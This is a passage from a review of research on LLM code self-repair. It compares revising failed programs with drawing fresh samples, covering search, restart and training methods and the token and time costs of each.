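| Empty program (fresh sample) | 50% | 20% | 8% |

These are far higher than real fix rates, but only their order affects the choice. Most of the effort goes to the program that passes eight tests, but because the draws are random, a program with a lower average is sometimes chosen. The general method, called Thompson sampling, picks each option about as often as it is likely to be the best.

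Tang and colleagues tested REx mainly with GPT-4, allowing up to 300 calls per task on most benchmarks. On the competition problems in APPS, REx needed about half as many calls as the best earlier method to reach the same score. On 38 software verification tasks, it needed between a fifth and a half as many as the best alternative. It needed no fewer calls on the introductory APPS problems, and with the full number of calls it usually solved only slightly more tasks than the other methods.

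REx counts calls, so a long revision counts the same as a short fresh sample. It also has no rule for stopping early, so it continues until it finds a solution or runs out of budget.

Another weakness is that it relies on the share of tests passed. The `search` function with the missing last line fails every test but needs only one new line, while a program built on the wrong algorithm may pass nine tests out of ten. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeTriage, to use more information. The repair model first describes several possible edits. CodeTriage reads the test output, the diagnosis and each description, and estimates how many revisions it would take to fix the program that way. The software then writes and tests only the most promising edit.

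On 5,001 faulty programs that could all be fixed by revision, CodeTriage needed 11.5 revisions on average. The best method based on test results needed 14.6, and random choice needed 16.5. The advantage was much smaller when Sharony and colleagues used CodeTriage with 11 other repair models and kept programs that revision might not be able to fix. CodeTriage solved 84.8% of the tasks within 16 revisions, and REx solved 83.8%.

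*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that an ordinary revision loop may not need such an algorithm. According to the paper, a language model given its earlier attempts already approximates Thompson sampling, because its training data includes code histories in which failed attempts precede a working one. The paper's evidence that programs stay diverse from round to round is indirect, and it is hard to reconcile with *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, in which many failed runs produced the same program ten times.

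### Repair against five fresh samples

Arimbur compared up to four revisions with five fresh samples on HumanEval. Revision seems clearly more token-efficient. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with 112,000 tokens when revising, and 90.9% with 231,000 tokens when sampling afresh.

However, the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampling run apparently generated all five programs for every problem. The last column gives an estimate of the most that sampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first success, assuming that the first sample succeeds as often as the turn 0 answer did.

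| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Five samples: solved | Five samples: tokens | Tokens if sampling stopped early (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 66,000 |

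With early stopping, sampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models. That result doesn't depend much on the assumption. Even if the 70B model's first sample had failed twice as often as its turn 0 answer, sampling would have used about 109,000 tokens, slightly fewer than repair.

The totals also give a rough estimate of the tokens used per attempt. The 70B model used about 280 tokens per fresh sample. If its turn 0 answers used the same number, its 72 revisions used about 910 tokens each, more than three times as many. The ratio is similar for the other three models. A revision therefore has to be more than three times as likely to succeed as a fresh sample to be a more efficient use of tokens.

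The 70B model's revisions solved 17 of the 28 problems that had failed at turn 0, or one for every four calls. Four more fresh samples per problem would have solved about 13, or roughly one for every eight or nine calls. Revision therefore solved about twice as many problems per call, but fewer per token. On these figures, someone with a slow test suite might reasonably choose revision, but fresh samples might suit someone who pays by the token.

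The scores don't fairly compare feedback with new attempts either, because Arimbur ran repair at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next token, and sampling at 0.8, which adds randomness. Fresh samples need some randomness, or they would nearly all be the same, but it might also have made the revisions better or worse. The 70B model's lead of 2.4 points is a difference of only four problems.

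Verma's study avoids both problems, since every retry had the same randomness and each run stopped at its first success. Fresh samples, which had worked better for small models, also used fewer tokens. Verma reports that the 1.5B model used 63,000 tokens with fresh samples and 129,000 with test results, while the 7B model used 49,000 and 55,000. These counts include only the tokens that the models wrote. Counting the failed programs and feedback they read would increase the total for revision further.

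### Ten patches per bug

Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues limited three models to ten patches per bug, because developers are unlikely to review more. They tried seven ways of dividing the ten, from a single batch to ten rounds of one patch each. After each round, the software checked the patches, and the model revised the first patch if the bug remained.

For models without extra training in repair, more rounds generally helped. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 28 of 217 bugs with ten patches in one round and 74 with two patches in each of five rounds (turn 0 and four revision turns). On the simpler HumanEval-Java, models without the extra training did best on average with three rounds. Models trained on bug fixes usually needed fewer rounds. One version of DeepSeek-Coder fixed 97 Defects4J bugs with one round but only 63 with five.

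However, the single batch was a weak substitute for fresh samples. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues generated it with beam search, which keeps the ten most likely answers without adding randomness, so the patches can be very similar. The models without extra training rarely fixed a bug with any patch after the fifth. The revision prompt also included the code of a failing test, which the first prompt left out. Some of the gain from 28 to 74 may have come from adding the test, and ten varied samples with the test in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

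### Restarting partway through

A loop can also start afresh partway through and then revise the new program. Adnan and Kuhn tested this by using the decay formula to predict when a model would have lost a given share of its initial effectiveness. At that point, the software deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. Each model had six attempts in total, with or without the restart.

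| Solved on HumanEval | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
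| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Restarting solved more problems in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer with the earlier restart. Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more. Restarting used a similar number of tokens or fewer, and for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 the number fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

This is good evidence for restarting, but not for using the formula to decide when to restart. Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare their restarts with restarting every model after a fixed number of revisions, such as two, or with six fresh samples. They also fitted the formula to results on the same HumanEval problems they used for the test. The weaker models gained most from the earlier restart, which fits the evidence that a poor first program does more harm as a starting point.

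### Equal waiting time

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) measured the time used, in seconds. Their system proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. At each point in the proof, one model proposes several steps. If Lean rejects a step, a second model can repair it using the error message.

| Proposed steps | Repairs per step | Seconds per theorem | Theorems proved |
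|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.7 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.3 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 54.9 | 20.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 83.9 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 116.0 | 29.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 191.6 | 33.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 200.5 | 34.8% |

Adding a repair always increased the number of theorems proved, and the first repair brought 84% to 96% of the gain from three repairs. A repair took hardly any extra time with one proposed step, but it added 76 seconds with five. Proposing three more steps instead added only slightly more time than that and proved more theorems. Linear interpolation between the results without repair suggests that the system could have proved about 25% of the theorems in 84 seconds by proposing more steps, compared with 23.8% with repair.

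So repair was the better use of time only when the system proposed very few steps. The repair model had four billion parameters and was much slower than the model that proposed the steps. A faster repair model might have changed the result.

### Cheap edits and general advice

The number of tokens a revision takes also depends on how much of the program the model rewrites. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used test results to find the lines most closely associated with failures and had models with 26 to 32 billion parameters replace only those lines. On 177 failed programs, an edit succeeded 4.4% of the time and a fresh sample 10.1%, but an edit took 22 generated tokens and a fresh sample 371.

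Under the decision rule, the first edit is a better choice than a fresh sample because it yields about seven times as many successes per generated token. Later edits are a worse choice. Sixteen edits together solved only 6.8% of the tasks, so the last 15 added 2.4 percentage points for about 325 tokens. A single fresh sample would have added far more for nearly the same number of tokens. In 49% of the edits, the model wrote back exactly the lines that the software had removed. This shows why the estimate of r has to change after every failure.

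Jha located the faulty lines using tests that an ordinary user wouldn't have, which should have favoured the edits. The token counts also favour the edits, because they exclude the program that the model had to read before each one.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied agents that act by writing programs and found that guided retries did better than fresh samples. Within five retries, agents given short written guidance recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for fresh samples, and used fewer tokens. The guidance didn't have to match the failure. Agents recovered from 86.1% of failures when given a fixed text for the task, and from the same share when given advice meant for a different kind of failure. The benefit therefore seems to have come from general advice about the task, which could also go into the prompt for a fresh sample.

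### Signs that a loop is stuck

The decision rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows for a particular task. Software can first estimate them from averages for similar tasks, then adjust the estimates as the run proceeds.

The clearest reason to stop revising is that the program hasn't changed, because the next prompt will then contain nothing new. If the prompt includes only the last attempt and the temperature is 0, the model will normally give the same answer every time. Comparing the code after removing comments and spacing also catches changes that have no effect. When the program is unchanged, sampling a new one without the failed program in the prompt is better than revising again, since Verma found far fewer near-copies when the prompt contained only the task.

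A recurring error is weaker evidence. On one of Arimbur's problems, Llama 3.1 8B failed with an assertion error on all five attempts, but on another it succeeded late after only assertion errors. A change in the error isn't a reliable sign of progress either. On one problem, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to an assertion error, back to a type error, and then to a correct program. On another, Llama 4 Maverick went from an assertion error to a name error, then to two more assertion errors, and finally to a program that ran too long. Repeated failure of the same test with the same wrong value is more informative, because the revisions have then had no visible effect on the fault.

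The number of tests passed has the weakness already described for REx. Several turns without an additional pass still make it less likely that another revision will succeed, but the software should combine this with other evidence. In Sharony and colleagues' experiments, a version of CodeTriage that used only numbers, such as the share of tests passed, needed 45% more revisions than one that also used the text of the feedback and the proposed edits.

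How a model responds to errors may be a better predictor of success than the errors themselves. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by coding agents contained at least one error. The agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. A revision that doesn't address the reported error is therefore a warning sign.

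If a wrong program passes every visible test, the loop ends before any of these signs can appear. Of the 488 failed programs that Jha examined, 212 (43%) passed all the visible tests.

If the check is unreliable and the loop keeps revising accepted answers, the software also has to detect when another round would do more harm than good. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which five compulsory rounds of repair on mathematics problems reduced the share of valid answers from 72.7% to 9.7%, even though a trained model checked the answers. The paper recommends stopping when the estimated gain from another round turns negative, instead of setting the number of rounds in advance.

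### Abandoning a run early

Coding agents can use tens of thousands of tokens before they submit a patch, so stopping a bad run early could save many of them. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Continue or Restart?* whether software can recognise such runs, using records of 147,002 attempts at real programming issues. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could tell difficult issues from easy ones to some extent. But when the predictors compared a successful and a failed run on the same issue, they picked the successful one only about half the time.

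They then simulated restarts with a fixed token budget. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the run continue solved more issues at lower average cost than restarting. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, a restart after 20,000 leaves only 55,000 for the new attempt, which has to explore the project again. Restarts guided by a predictor beat random ones by up to 2 percentage points, but almost entirely because they interrupted fewer runs on easy issues.

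In the largest set of records, only a third of the runs had edited any code by 20,000 tokens. The result is therefore evidence against judging a run before it has produced much. It doesn't apply directly to a short loop with several failed programs to compare.

The predictor's task is easier when a run is stopped without a restart, because giving up on a hard issue saves tokens whether or not the current attempt is unusually bad. Wang and colleagues, who described the token snowball, trained a small monitor that reads an agent's recent steps. When they set it to interrupt about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

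They also tried a compromise between revising and starting afresh. When the monitor stopped a run, a new one began without the old conversation, but the agent could inspect and apply the old code changes. With a more sensitive monitor setting, this raised the share of issues that Qwen3.6-27B resolved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old changes raised it only to 66.8%. Even a less sensitive setting, which raised the share by 3 to 4 points across three models, used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens than letting the runs continue.

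## Whether training and longer agent runs change the pattern

Training a model to revise makes its revisions more useful, but later ones still correct less than early ones. Most of the studies so far tested models as released. When researchers trained models on failed programs and their test results, revising began to work better than drawing an equal number of fresh samples. But one trained model corrected about 70% less per turn in its later revisions than in its first three. Agents in long runs can keep improving for many more turns, but they do more than repeatedly correct one answer.

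### Reward after the final attempt

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models by reinforcement learning on about 12,700 programming-contest problems. At each turn, the model received the problem, its earlier programs and their results on the visible tests. A run ended when a program passed those tests or after three attempts.

In one problem, the model had to write a program that finds the largest remainder from dividing one number by another when both lie in a given range. For the range 8 to 26, the answer is 12 (26 divided by 14), but the model's first program printed 13. Its second program tried every divisor, which took too long for a range of almost a billion numbers. Its third calculated the best divisor directly and passed.

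At the end of the run, the model received a reward of 1 if its final program passed every visible and hidden test and −1 if it didn't, with a penalty of 0.2 for any reply without valid code. To share the reward across turns, a second network estimated the final reward before each reply. If the estimate was −0.4 and the next program passed every test, every token in that reply received a credit of 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4.

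The table shows the share of test problems solved with three programs.

| Model | Three fresh samples | One program and up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to revise | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained on single answers | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to revise | 30.3% | 40.1% |

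Before this training, revision scored little or no higher than fresh sampling. Afterwards, it scored almost ten points higher for the 70B model. Training on single answers also made that model better at revising, so some of the skill doesn't depend on practice with failed programs.

The untrained models often repeated the same program, while the trained ones made larger changes. To test whether those changes responded to the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with test results from an unrelated problem. The trained models then solved fewer problems, and the drop grew with the number of turns. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. The models had therefore learned both to use feedback and to try a series of different programs.

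Training didn't remove the limit on how many turns are useful. With the total number of programs fixed, runs of up to five attempts did best, and allowing ten didn't help further.

### Imitating the best program

A single reward at the end of a run gives little information about which attempt deserved it. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, avoided this problem with a method called μCode, in which the model learns by imitation:

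1. The model writes and revises programs for each training problem, and the software records every attempt and test result.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns to score a program from the problem and the code alone.
3. For each problem, the software finds the highest-scoring program among all those collected.
4. It makes this program the target for every recorded situation, whether the model had failed twice or had not yet started.
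5. The model trains to write the target in each situation, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier learns from pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of right program − score of wrong program))))

The loss is 0.31 if the right program scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped.

Using one target for every situation makes sense only if the model can reach a correct program from anywhere in a single turn. Jain and colleagues call this property one-step recoverability. For a state s, meaning the problem and everything tried so far, let V*(s) be the best total reward still obtainable. Let Q*(s, a) be the best total after writing program a. The cost of choosing a is then

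A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for one-step recovery as −1 ≤ A*(s, a) ≤ 0. If each turn can earn up to one point, a bad program loses at most that turn's point, because the next program can still be perfect. In a task where mistakes are permanent, a bad first move could lose the points from every later turn too. The total loss from imitation errors can then grow with the square of the number of turns, whereas with one-step recovery it grows only in proportion to that number.

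The argument is about a perfect programmer, who could ignore the failed attempts and write a correct program from the problem statement. Such a program exists for any solvable problem, but we can't infer from its existence how likely a real model is to write it next.

The results were mixed even over three attempts. The table shows the share of problems solved when the model wrote one program per turn.

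| Method | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single attempt | 36.5% | 28.0% | 52.1% | 59.8% |
| Untrained, up to two revisions | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Trained on its own successful runs | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| μCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

μCode beat the untrained model with revisions in two of the four columns. When the 1B model wrote five programs per turn and the software chose among them, its success rose at each turn, while the other methods gained little after the first. But the curve stops at revision turn 2, too early to show a later plateau. The shared target also means that a model can learn to write the right program without learning anything from the feedback.

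### Testing recovery in one turn

COBALT relies on the same assumption but applies it more cautiously. Chen and colleagues recorded runs of up to three turns and kept only those with at least one correct program. They cut each run into partial histories and trained a model to write the next program for each history.

The researchers also sorted 250 contest problems by how many of 16 recorded runs contained a correct program. The table compares Qwen3 8B with and without COBALT training. Both versions had already been trained on single answers.

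| Runs with a right program | Solved without COBALT | Solved with COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

Training helped in every group, but the model still failed about 92% of the time on the hardest problems. This result partly reflects how difficult the problems were, because a run that was right at turn 0 also counted as recoverable.

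A more direct test started from 572 saved histories. The next program's pass rate on hidden tests was 12.9% in the recorded runs and 25.1% after training. Even after training, the model often failed to recover in one turn, although these histories came from runs that had contained a correct program.

Later turns still corrected less after training. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 8B with COBALT solved 26.8% of the problems at turn 0, 34.9% at revision turn 3 and 38.5% at revision turn 8. The first three revisions corrected a net 11% of the wrong programs, or about 3.8% per turn. The next five corrected a net 5.5% of those remaining, or about 1.1% per turn. These figures are net because the model also revised programs that had passed the visible tests, and could break them. The model had trained on no more than three turns, so lack of practice may explain some of the drop.

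Training with feedback can also make a model rely on it too much. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests on 184 problems. Over eight revisions, the trained Qwen model's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse. When the training data included false test results, the model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, but it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, apparently because it had become less likely to act on feedback.

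### Credit for useful failures

*MURPHY* (2025) rewards a failed program when its test results lead to a better revision. The model writes several revisions of each failed program, and the failed program receives the highest score that any of them reaches. If a program passes 20% of the tests and its three revisions pass 0%, 50% and 100%, its reward rises from 0.2 to 1. An alternative rule averages the program's own score with the mean score of its revisions, which gives (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.35.

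With the maximum rule, OLMo-2 7B solved 45.5% of HumanEval at turn 0 and 52.2% after two revisions, correcting 12% of its failures. With the average rule, it went from 37.4% to 41.9%, correcting 7%. Most of the difference in final scores was already present at turn 0. The choice of rule mattered much less for Qwen3 1.7B.

A reward based only on the final program can fail to favor correct first attempts. A model that solves 40% of tasks at first and fixes half of the rest finishes at 70%, as does one that solves 60% and fixes a quarter of the rest. Both earn the same reward, although the first has twice the fix rate and needs more revisions. *MusaCoder* (2026), a project that trains models to write programs for graphics processors, therefore focuses training mainly on the first attempt. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a coding agent with a reward of 1.5 for a correct first patch and 1.0 for one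 that needed revision.

Training over several turns may also improve a model's first attempts without making it much better at repairing failed ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports this for Dafny, a language in which software checks a proof that the program meets its specification. After a failed check, the model often made trivial edits instead of repairing the proof, and successful repairs remained rare.

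These methods all take their reward from an outside check. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) instead had models judge their own revisions and train on those judgments. On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters from 31.0% to 42.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 53.3%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly equal accuracy, at 52.8% and 53.6%. A larger model may therefore need less outside checking, at least on puzzles of this kind.

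In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model predicts what its program will print on each visible test, then uses these predictions as feedback. Training starts with real test results, because a model that predicts poorly might otherwise learn to ignore its predictions.

### Revising for speed

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel has to be correct, but it can also always be faster. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

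score = 0.3 + (running time of the standard version ÷ running time of the kernel)

Each kernel also gets part of the credit for those that follow it. The credit for turn t is

credit = score(t) + 0.4 × score(t + 1) + 0.16 × score(t + 2) + ...

Suppose the first kernel fails, the second matches the standard version's speed and the third is twice as fast. Their scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3, and their credits are 0.89, 2.22 and 2.3. The failed kernel receives credit because it led to better ones.

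At each turn, the model received its earlier kernels, their test results and speeds, and short summaries of its reasoning. Keeping the full reasoning would have added tens of thousands of tokens within a few turns.

Baronio and colleagues then had three models generate 128 kernels per task, divided in different ways. Each cell shows the average speed of the best kernel relative to the standard version, then the share of 100 tasks with a correct kernel.

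| Training | 128 single kernels | 32 runs, three revisions | 16 runs, seven revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (QwQ-32B) | 0.42×, 54% | 0.47×, 52% | 0.53×, 57% |
| On single kernels | 0.70×, 73% | 0.81×, 79% | 0.85×, 82% |
| On four-turn runs (Kevin) | 0.65×, 76% | 1.02×, 83% | 1.10×, 82% |

Revision produced faster kernels than fresh samples for all three models, with the largest gain for Kevin. Going from three revisions to seven made Kevin's kernels 8% faster but didn't produce correct kernels for any more tasks. The comparison is based on the number of kernels, not tokens, which favours longer runs.

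### Reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might help them interpret a failed test. Zhang and Kothari's *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (June 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models that don't reason this way, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. It used the 32 LeetCode problems that the models had failed most often in an earlier test, and allowed up to nine revisions. The reasoning models kept solving more problems as they revised, while the others often levelled off after one or two attempts.

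The models' responses to different failures suggest where reasoning helped. The table combines the Python and Java results for each pair of models and shows how often the next program passed more tests.

| Failure | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 163 of 292 (56%) | 244 of 892 (27%) |
| Program too slow | 25 of 111 (23%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |

Reasoning was associated with much better responses to wrong answers but made little difference when the program needed a faster algorithm. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that were all too slow. However, a model can pass more tests without solving the problem, and a model that gets stuck adds many failures to these totals.

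The study also overstates what revision achieved. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in the earlier test, but Zhang and Kothari chose those problems because models had failed them. Sampling a second, independent answer to each problem would probably have solved some, and the study did not test this. It did not equalize token use either, even though a reasoning model can try and reject several approaches within one turn.

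Differences in the tasks and turn limits also affect where a plateau appears.

| Study | Tasks | Revisions allowed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur | Short functions | 4 | Fix rate falls below 4% |
| *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* | Short functions and contest problems | 10 | First revision brings 53% of the gain |
| Chen and colleagues, COBALT | Contest problems | 8 | Gains continue but shrink |
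| Zhang and Kothari | 32 often-failed contest problems | 9 | Reasoning models improve for longer |

Strong models make few errors on short functions, so later revisions have more room to help on hard problems. Reasoning models can still plateau. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired only one program at the fourth revision across Arimbur's two benchmarks. Even in Zhang and Kothari's study, DeepSeek-R1 levelled off after the eighth attempt in a trial on ten of the problems.

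### Long agent runs and program search

A long run can keep progressing even if the fix rate for each fault falls quickly. Suppose an agent has to write five functions and spends three turns on each. Its first attempt is right half the time, the first revision fixes 30% of the failures and the second fixes 10% of those left. Each function then has a 50% chance of being right after one turn, 65% after two and 68.5% after three. Over 15 turns, the expected number of working functions rises from 0.5 to 3.4. A graph of the whole run shows steady progress because the agent keeps starting new functions, and the first turn on each adds the most.

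"Turn" can also refer to different amounts of work. *ExecCritic* allows the agent up to 40 turns in each revision round, so five rounds can involve 200 agent turns but only five revisions in the sense used for single programs.

Agents can also obtain new information by writing another test or measuring a different part of the program. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested how much such information helps, using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. If the pattern should match any string that starts with "a" and ends with "b", but the model's version allows no other letters, the checker might report that "acb" should also match. If the model made another mistake later, the checker would report a different example.

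With these counterexamples, the agent kept making useful revisions and solved 90% of 30 tasks within four turns, compared with 23% when it received only error messages. In a longer run, its patterns passed the hidden tests for all 30 tasks, but only 77% also passed tests designed to break them, so the counterexamples did not guarantee a correct general rule.

Graded scores also extend progress, because code that already passes can still be improved. On one of Kevin's tasks, the first kernel ran at 1.06 times the standard speed. The first revision failed to compile, and the second ran at only 0.61 times the standard speed. The third reached 1.19, the next two made no measurable difference, and the sixth reached 1.93. A pass/fail check would have ended the run after the first kernel, before the largest improvement.

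But the best score so far can rise even if a model learns nothing from its attempts. If each attempt gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, the expected best of n attempts is

n ÷ (n + 1)

This is 0.50 after one attempt, 0.75 after three and 0.91 after ten. A rising curve is therefore evidence that revision helps only if it is higher than the curve for fresh samples, as Kevin's was for speed.

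Evolutionary program search deliberately uses this effect. Like REx, it keeps every scored program and repeatedly picks a promising one for the model to alter, so the search can recover from a bad change or switch to another approach. This can be expensive, and Baronio and colleagues cite a cost of $15 per kernel for one such system.

Some searches change the tests as well. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes CoSPlay, which improves a collection of programs and a collection of tests together when no trusted tests exist. A model's tests often share the same mistakes as the code it wrote with them, so CoSPlay uses each collection to find errors in the other. A gain from such a search could come from better tests, better programs or more candidates.

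Asuka-Bench shows that progress on a project can differ from success at fixing individual errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually completed every website, although the average fix rate for individual checks across models had already fallen by the second revision. To test whether repeated correction itself works in long runs, researchers would need to track each failed check separately and record how many times the agent had already tried to fix it. They would also need to compare those attempts with fresh ones that used the same number of tokens and had the same tests.
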